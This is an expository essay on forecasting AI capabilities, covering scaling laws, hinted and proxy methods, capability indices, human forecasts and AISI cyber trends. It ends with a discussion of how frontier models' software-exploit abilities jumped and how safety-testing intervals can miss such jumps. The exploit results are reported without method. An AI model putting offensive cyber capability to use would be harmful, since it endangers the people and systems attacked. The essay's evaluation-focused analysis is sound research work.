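Many of these tests are multiple choice, which adds another difficulty. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a score is calculated. The calculation starts with the probability the model gives the right option, out of everything it could have written. The software divides this by the total probability of all the listed options, and the model earns a point if the right option has the largest share.

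Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40% on a question with four options. It gets the point if the three wrong options have 20% each, but not if one of them has the remaining 60%. Even an accurate forecast of the right option's probability is therefore not enough to predict whether the model gets the point.

The team tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the score followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the right option's probability. When that probability was first divided by the total for all the options, the share fell to 40%. Marking answers as right or wrong lowered it further. The Brier score, which had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in Schaeffer's earlier paper, didn't restore the lost correlation,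 because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

These fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole test. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them was close to beating the right answer. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which could make this easier. However, among questions with the same probability for the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

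### From compute to loss to accuracy

A common method splits the forecast into two steps. The developer trains several small models and measures each one's loss on the correct answers to a task, which often keeps improving while accuracy is flat. The first step fits a power law to these losses and extends it to the compute of the large model. The second converts the forecast loss into accuracy, usually with a sigmoid, the S-shaped function

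$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which rises from 0 to 1.

Converting loss to accuracy magnifies errors, just as converting per-token accuracy to exact match does. If accuracy climbs from 12% to 50% as the loss falls from 0.65 to 0.60, a forecast loss of 0.60 that is off by up to 0.02 could mean an accuracy anywhere from 31% to 69%.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tried the method on Delphi, a series of open models that a single recipe produced at training budgets from 3·10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest solved 25.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while every model below 10²² FLOP solved 2% or less. With both steps fitted to the smaller models alone, the forecast was almost a flat line at zero, and it missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. The losses were improving, but every loss in the data went with an accuracy near zero,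 so nothing indicated where the sigmoid would start to rise.

The researchers added eleven stronger models from outside the series, which supplied the missing part of the sigmoid. The forecasts were still poor when they held out several of the larger Delphi models, because small errors in the first step led to large errors in predicted accuracy. A company training a model stronger than any available one would have no stronger models to add.

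### Fitting accuracy directly

In December 2025, a team at Apple proposed leaving out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, relate accuracy *Q* to training compute *C* by

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where *A* and *α* are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. If *α* is 0.3 and a model scores 20%, models with ten and a hundred times the compute should score 45% and 67%, while models with a tenth and a hundredth of the compute should score 4% and 0.2%.

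For this experiment, the team trained models with up to 17 billion weights, all on 20 training tokens per weight. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6·10²¹ FLOP and forecast runs up to 6.7 times larger. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points across twelve tests, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science exam questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct fit was off by an average of 1.5 points, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7.

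A curve that fits small models well can still predict larger ones badly. On ARC-Challenge, one version of the two-step method fitted the smaller runs better than a more flexible direct formula did, but gave a worse forecast.

Krajewski and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that task scores are unpredictable, but the two findings are compatible. The Apple team kept the training recipe fixed and excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above guessing. It also reports that fits are unreliable until the training budget passes a threshold that differs from task to task. The method therefore works over a modest increase in compute, once an ability has begun to show. When the team trained on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at the guessing level, so a curve fitted to one training mixture is a poor guide to performance with another.

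### Getting a signal from models that score zero

Developers most want forecasts for tasks on which their small models score zero. One approach is to sample answers until the model succeeds, as Hu and colleagues did when they measured success rates of around one in 100,000. This requires a reliable way to check answers, but no change to the model or the task. However, each tenfold drop in the success rate takes ten times as many attempts to measure.

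Developers can run fewer attempts if they model how success grows with the number of attempts. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law with two variables, training compute and the number of attempts, to scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used up to 32 attempts per problem and less than 6·10²¹ FLOP of training compute, and the law's average error on larger values was 2.8 points.

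Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2024. They trained small models further on varying amounts of data from the task, which makes scores begin to rise at a smaller model size. They then fitted a law that includes the amount of this data, and extrapolated it towards zero data to forecast how a large model would perform without the further training. The method requires suitable training examples, and the further training could teach part of the ability it is supposed to reveal.

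A third remedy avoids generating answers. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict much of a correct solution written by someone else. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run an expert's solution through a model once and record its prediction at every token. They use measures such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely and how uncertain the model was. They then average each measure over the solution, sometimes giving more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model was unsure. Ten measures and eight ways of weighting them give 80 possible proxies for the test score.

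The team chooses a proxy by fitting a curve for each candidate to the first half of the available checkpoints and keeping the one whose curve best predicts the second half. They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Using checkpoints up to step 80,000, they fitted curves relating accuracy to the proxy, to the loss on web text and to compute, then compared the curves' predictions with the accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The table gives the errors in percentage points for five of the ten tests and the average over all ten.

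| Test | Proxy | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten tests | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The average error is less than half that of the alternatives, but the proxy was the best predictor on only five of the ten tests, and no single proxy worked best everywhere. The curves only convert a proxy value into an accuracy, so a full forecast would have to predict the proxy first. The team tested that step separately over a roughly fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of 3% of the proxy's range. All the pretraining results come from a single run of one model, so they show that early training can predict later training but don't test whether small models can predict large ones.

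The evidence is stronger for using the proxies to rank existing models. Across 18 models and six difficult reasoning tests, a combination of the proxies had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation for loss on web text was 0.36.

### Base models and agent tasks

Forecasting is even harder for agents. A base model usually can't call tools in the required format, so it scores near zero on long software tasks whatever its potential. Shorter programming tests are an unreliable substitute. The ranking of ten base models on HumanEval had a correlation of −0.39 with their ranking, after further training, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

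Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, a paper from NVIDIA, start instead from runs in which a strong agent solved the task. They replay each run and repeat the task's tests after every change to the code. The first change that makes the tests pass is the decisive step. The base model receives the record of everything before that step, and the researchers then measure one of three things:

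- how much probability the model gives to the action that the agent took, adjusted for the length of the text;
- how often it picks that action from four options, when the other three are changes that failed the tests;
- how often at least one of its own attempts, out of 16 in the reported comparison, passes the tests.

The rankings from these measures had correlations of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.99 with the ranking on SWE-bench Verified after training. With ten models, a correlation of 0.99 means that only one pair of adjacent models swapped places. The choice of step also helped, because averaging the first measure over every step of a run lowered its correlation from 0.96 to 0.92.

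This is impressive for a test of models that can't yet do the task, though ten models is a small sample, and they came from several developers with different training methods. Yu and colleagues wanted to help developers choose which base model to train further. Their measures rank models but don't predict their scores. The measures also work only if another model has already solved the task, so they can't show when a task will be solved for the first time.

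### Hinted scaling laws

van Adrichem and colleagues developed the most general of these methods. They make a test easier by an adjustable amount, called the hint level *H*, so that even small models sometimes succeed. They fit a law to the scores at all hint levels and use it to forecast the large model's score without hints, at *H* = 0.

They tried three kinds of hint. Truncation puts the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt, so at *H* = 0.3 the model can read the first 30%. Masking shows the whole solution with random words blanked out, and fewer words are blank as *H* rises. The researchers removed the final answers from the solutions so that a model couldn't simply copy them. The third kind, logit mixing, uses a stronger model as a teacher. The software samples each token from a weighted sum of the two models' token scores, *z*:

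$$s = z_{\text{model}} + H\,z_{\text{teacher}}$$

At *H* = 0 the small model writes the answer alone, and at very high values of *H* the teacher effectively writes it. For Delphi, the teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion weights that had the full solution in its prompt.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level in every model. With half the words masked, every Delphi model from 9·10¹⁸ FLOP upwards solved more than 7% of the GSM8K problems, although nearly all of them had solved almost none unaided. More help had much the same effect as more compute, so a single formula could cover both:

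$$\text{accuracy} = \max\left(F,\; L + (A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right)$$

Here *C* is the base-10 logarithm of the compute or the number of weights. *F* is the score before it starts to rise, *L* and *A* are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve, and the three *β* constants set the curve's position and steepness. The ratio of *β*₂ to *β*₁ is the increase in *C* that has the same effect as raising the hint level by 1. If *β*₁ were 2 and *β*₂ were 6, a hint level of 0.5 would have the same effect as using about 32 times as much compute.

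To make a forecast, the researchers test the small models at many hint levels, fit the six constants, and then enter the large model's compute with *H* set to zero. Two small models may both score zero without help, but if one needs much less help to reach 20%, the fit can use that difference.

The best result came from logit mixing on Delphi. A law fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same small models' scores without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the target's compute. Across nine different sets of smaller models, the hinted forecast had an average error of 3.3 points. The average error rose to 10.2 points with only one seed per training budget, as one would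 expect if chance in training affects small models' scores.

Most developers will not have a suitable teacher, because it must split text into tokens the same way as the models under test. They can instead use the simpler method of averaging the forecasts from truncation and masking. On Delphi, one forecast was too high and the other too low when extrapolating more than tenfold, so the average did well partly because the errors cancelled. The researchers also tested families of Qwen and Gemma models on AIME's competition mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Across all families and tests, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, an ordinary law fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

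An ordinary sigmoid is easy to beat when the data are almost entirely zeros. A fairer baseline uses the number of attempts as the hint level, so that each doubling of attempts raises *H* by one. This baseline also generally improved on the ordinary law, but it did worse than the average of truncation and masking.

Help is useful only if stronger models gain more from it than weaker ones. Suppose the software simply gives the correct answer with probability *H*. The score is then

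$$H + (1-H)\times\text{score without hints}$$

and all models that score zero unaided get identical scores at every hint level. van Adrichem and colleagues prove that such a hint can never improve on the best forecast from the original scores.

Real hints can fail in other ways. Delphi models below 10²² FLOP solved at most 12% of problems even when the truncated solution left out only the answer, so very weak models benefit little from this kind of hint. With Qwen2.5, logit mixing at moderate hint levels gave smaller models higher scores than larger ones. The smaller models' logits differed less between tokens, so the teacher's logits changed their choice of token more often. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely removed the problem and cut the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose this correction after seeing what had gone wrong.

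Finishing a half-written solution may not take the same ability as finding one. The accurate forecasts suggest that the two abilities are related closely enough for the method to work on these tests. But Delphi was the only series in the study built for this purpose with one set of training data, and its target was a single model trained with one seed. The method also needs correct, readable solutions, which will be hardest to get for tasks that no model can yet do.

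### How carefully the small models were tuned

A forecast can also fail because the small models were trained badly. Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how far each step of gradient descent moves the weights. A poor choice makes a model perform worse than others of its size, and a curve fitted to the results of several such models will have the wrong slope.

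In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how much tuning a scaling law needs. They fitted laws for pretraining loss to models with 4 to 34 million weights and checked them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each scale and kept the best, no law was visible. With 16 combinations, the results were still too noisy to fit reliably, and with 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. It was accurate only with 256. Other disputed choices, such as which weights to count, made little difference.

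Small models need this much tuning because fewer combinations work well for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of combinations ended within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations has about a 28% chance of finding one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. Light tuning therefore makes the smaller model look worse than it is and exaggerates the benefit of size.

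The search takes relatively little compute, since one run with a billion weights uses as much as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. But even with thorough tuning, long extrapolations aren't reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The laws agreed closely near the data but diverged further out, mainly because small models give little information about *E*, the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes. The researchers also compared two transformer designs, and one was better throughout the range they tested. Their forecast of whether the other would eventually overtake it depended on whether they assumed the same *E* for both.

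These experiments measured loss, so they don't show how much tuning a forecast of accuracy needs. It seems unlikely to need less than a forecast of loss, at least in the two-step method, where any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy.

### What the methods assume

All of these methods require a known task. Someone has to write the questions and decide which answers are correct, and hints, proxies and agent runs also require worked solutions. GPT-3's developers could have plotted three-digit addition scores for their smaller models because they had thought of testing it. These methods can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought of, because there are no scores from smaller models to extrapolate.

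The methods also assume that the training recipe stays fixed, or at least that changes to it don't affect performance on the task. Researchers can keep the data and design constant in a series like Delphi, but companies change both from one model to the next. They then add instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and tools, which can change a score as much as a large increase in compute. Krajewski and colleagues say that laws fitted to pretrained models may need new terms to account for later training.

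The third assumption is that performance changes smoothly from the small models to the large one. Hinting also relies on this assumption, because the formula has a sigmoid built in and the fit only finds its position. A developer can test the assumption by using the smallest models to forecast the largest one already trained. If that forecast fails, the method is unlikely to work for larger models. Even if it succeeds, the curve could still bend at a scale nobody has reached, as it does on tasks with U-shaped scaling.

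## How forecasts of the strongest models' abilities have fared

Outsiders rarely have a series of small models built the same way as the strongest commercial ones, so they usually plot the best score so far against time and extend the line. Since 2024 this has worked well for an index that combines many tests, but much less well for single abilities.

### A steady index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, it draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, with at least four scores for each model. The method assumes that model *m* scores

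$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

on benchmark *b*, where *σ* is the same S-shaped function that forecasters use to convert loss into accuracy. *C* is the model's general capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A single fit estimates all of these numbers, so models that took different tests can share a scale. The units are arbitrary. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new results.

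Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to write out their reasoning. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration slightly earlier, to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15.

The rate of 15 points a year that Epoch AI calculated at the end of 2025 has since held up. GPT-5.2 Pro led in December 2025 with 155.1 points. At that rate, the top score would be 160.5 in late April 2026 and 162.5 in early June. GPT-5.5 Pro led in late April with 161.7, and Claude Fable 5 led in early June with 162.5. An older projection also did reasonably well. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* projected that each year would bring about as much progress as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is 12.4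 points on the current scale and gives 161.2 for June.

The near-perfect match for Fable 5 is partly luck, since its 90% interval runs from 159 to 166. Its score may also be too low. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers could not evaluate the model fully, because it refused some prompts and the service sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

The same method would have failed badly two years earlier. In Epoch's table, GPT-4 kept its lead for almost a year after its release in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points. Someone who extended the old rate of 8 points a year forward from April 2024 would have forecast about 145 for June 2026, nearly 18 points too low.

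### Why averages are steadier

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* compares predicting benchmark performance to predicting the weather. Nobody can say months ahead whether a particular day in July will be hot, but the month's average temperature is fairly safe to predict. Likewise, some benchmarks improve sooner than expected and others later, and averaging partly cancels these errors.

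How far they cancel depends on whether the surprises are related. If forecasts for single tests are typically off by *s*, and the errors on any two tests have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error for the average of *n* tests is

$$s\,\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If forecasts for 36 tests are each typically off by 30 points, the forecast of the average score is off by only 5 points when the errors are unrelated, but by about 16 when they have a correlation of 0.25. Adding more tests hardly reduces the error in the correlated case. Reasoning training led to correlated errors because it was a surprise that improved scores on many tests at once.

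Scores on a single benchmark can also jump while the index rises steadily. Between March and September 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, rose from 0.5% to 62.7% on the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. The odds of success rose about 330-fold. At 14 points a year, the index would have risen by about 6 points over those six months, so the odds would have to multiply by about 2.6 for each point.

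Scores on other benchmarks rise less steeply. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports less than 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for Fable 5. The two models are 12.5 points apart on the index, so the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of at least 1.4 per point. A forecaster in March could not have known how steeply ARC-AGI-3 scores would rise, because scores near zero contain almost no information about the slope. Part of that rise may also have come from progress specific to games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

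The contrast continued after September. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says this improvement extends to tasks it never explicitly trained the model for. On a coding test, the same upgrade raised the score from 56.3% to 69.9%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the version OpenAI launched on 17 November scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks.

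Some abilities lag behind. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a complex board game to test whether models improve with repeated attempts, and found that they struggled to learn from experience. A developer could not tell from a forecast that the index will reach 175 whether models will still struggle with this.

### Forecasts by people

Human forecasters can consider more than a trend line, but their record is uneven. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best benchmark scores as of June 2022. They predicted 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but the best model scored 50%. On MMLU they predicted 57%, and the best score was 68%. They overestimated image classifiers' resistance to deliberately altered pictures, predicting 70% when the best system scored 66%.

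In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for longer-range forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the outcomes that had occurred by summer 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters, % | AI experts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
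| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3 | 8.6 |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters did worse. The four mistakes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all of them.

A later study by the institute surveyed experts about a potentially dangerous ability. Most did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. Follow-up testing suggested that a model released in April 2025 already matched such a team.

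Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 74.5% in August, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in November. When the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025, they estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had expected. Hinton was further off in 2016, when he said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Programs became good at reading particular kinds of scan, but that is only part of a radiologist's job.

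### A cyber trend that two models broke

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long cyberattack tasks take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model working without help succeeds 80% of the time. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for the length of cyber tasks models can complete fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Extrapolating from Sonnet 4.5's result at these rates gives lengths of about 28 and 40 minutes for April 2026. That month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. AISI's suite has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five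 on every attempt.

AISI had fitted a curve to past results but stated that it was not a prediction. The size of the jump is also uncertain, because only a few experts have timed themselves on the six longest tasks. No task is longer than 12 hours, so the suite cannot show where the models would start to fail. AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

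On broader measures, the same models look closer to trend. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on Epoch's index, slightly below the trend line from GPT-5.2 Pro. AISI also analysed software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, and found a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. The small difference is limited evidence that Mythos Preview is on trend, because one new point rarely moves a fitted line much. Leaving out any one earlier model changed AISI's own estimate by a similar amount.

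By contrast, *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reports that the line on Anthropic's internal version of the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steeply as before when Mythos Preview was included, depending on where the new line starts. The range is wide because few existing tests were hard enough for the model.

### Did Anthropic train Mythos Preview to attack software?

In Anthropic's own account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. This is plausible, because finding a flaw takes much the same understanding whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it.

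The word "explicitly" does not rule out security material in the training data, though. Any large collection of code includes reports of flaws and their fixes. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further than Anthropic, stating that the company did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. Outsiders can't check either claim without access to the training data. An experiment that removed security material from training would be more informative, but Carlini and colleagues do not report one.

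Anthropic's measurements show how abruptly its models improved at exploiting software flaws. A month before it reported results for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times and got partway in 29 more cases by gaining control of a key part of the processor's memory.

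All-or-nothing scoring may explain some of this, since an attack often needs several steps in a row to work. Another of the team's tests gives partial credit, grading the crashes a model causes in open-source programs from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of the program). Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest grades, two to four times as many as Opus 4.6, depending on how one reads the older counts. The number in the highest grade rose from zero to ten.

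Assessments of Mythos Preview range from alarmed to calm. AISI called it a step up in a field where models were already improving rapidly. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a "step-change over previous frontier models". WVU's *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat, but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (2026) gives Mohammad Ahmad's view in its title. He and Anthropic could both be right, since a sudden gain in a model's ability need not change the basic principles of defending a network.

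### Why predictable loss makes the problem worse

Four years before Mythos Preview, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that scaling laws give companies a reason to build models whose abilities they can't foresee. Scaling laws make the investment less risky because a company can calculate how much a lower loss will cost and expect a better product on average, but it can't calculate which harmful abilities the model will have. Fewer investors would pay for larger models if nothing about them were predictable, and developers could prepare safeguards in advance if they could also predict the harmful abilities.

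An ability can go unnoticed even when it improves without sudden jumps. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants and asked whether each would reoffend, a use they oppose. Accuracy rose with model size, reaching 63% in a model with 52 billion weights, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial program for this purpose. When the descriptions included race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The model wasn't built to judge defendants, and nobody would have discovered this bias without asking it to do so.

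Among other remedies, they recommended tests that search for unknown abilities, deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and government monitoring. They also wanted more public computing power for academics, who could not afford to study the largest models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since written, in its assessment of AI and cyber threats up to 2027, that "technical surprise is likely".

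Outsiders still depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. t3n (2026), a German technology magazine, reports that OpenAI has released internal measurements of its systems' abilities for the first time. Companies usually keep such figures secret from competitors.

### Testing intervals and safety margins

Developers' safety frameworks define levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, and require tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model fell just short of the warning level, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be only two-thirds of the dangerous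 amount. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

Later versions rely less on fixed ratios. Anthropic's current policy, in force since February 2026, centres on risk reports, which the company has committed to publishing every three to six months. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its danger levels. Companies also add safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model of that name as "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and says it meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

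A margin works only if the ability grows about as fast as the developer expected. If the ability doubles every 8 months, it grows 1.7-fold between tests six months apart, so a twofold margin is enough. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 2.4-fold and can pass from below the warning level to above the danger level between tests. A jump like the one on the Firefox test is even harder to catch. If Anthropic had set the warning level at a 5% success rate, Opus 4.6 would have been far below it and Mythos Preview, if the number of attempts was similar, far above it.

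Abilities can also change between scheduled tests without a new release. AISI tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview on two simulated company networks. It broke through the second in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A better harness can also raise a model's scores without further training, so a rule that requires tests only after more computing power has gone into training would miss this improvement.

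More frequent tests would shorten the time in which a model can cross a threshold unnoticed, but they can't give early warning if every result is zero. Partial-credit scores and adjustable hints are more useful for that. A developer could measure how much of a working attack a model must be given before it can complete the rest, and base the warning level on that amount. The tests must also be hard enough. Mythos Preview solved most of Anthropic's existing cyber benchmarks, so Carlini and colleagues turned to looking for unknown flaws in real software. This test has no maximum score, but it also has no earlier trend to extrapolate.
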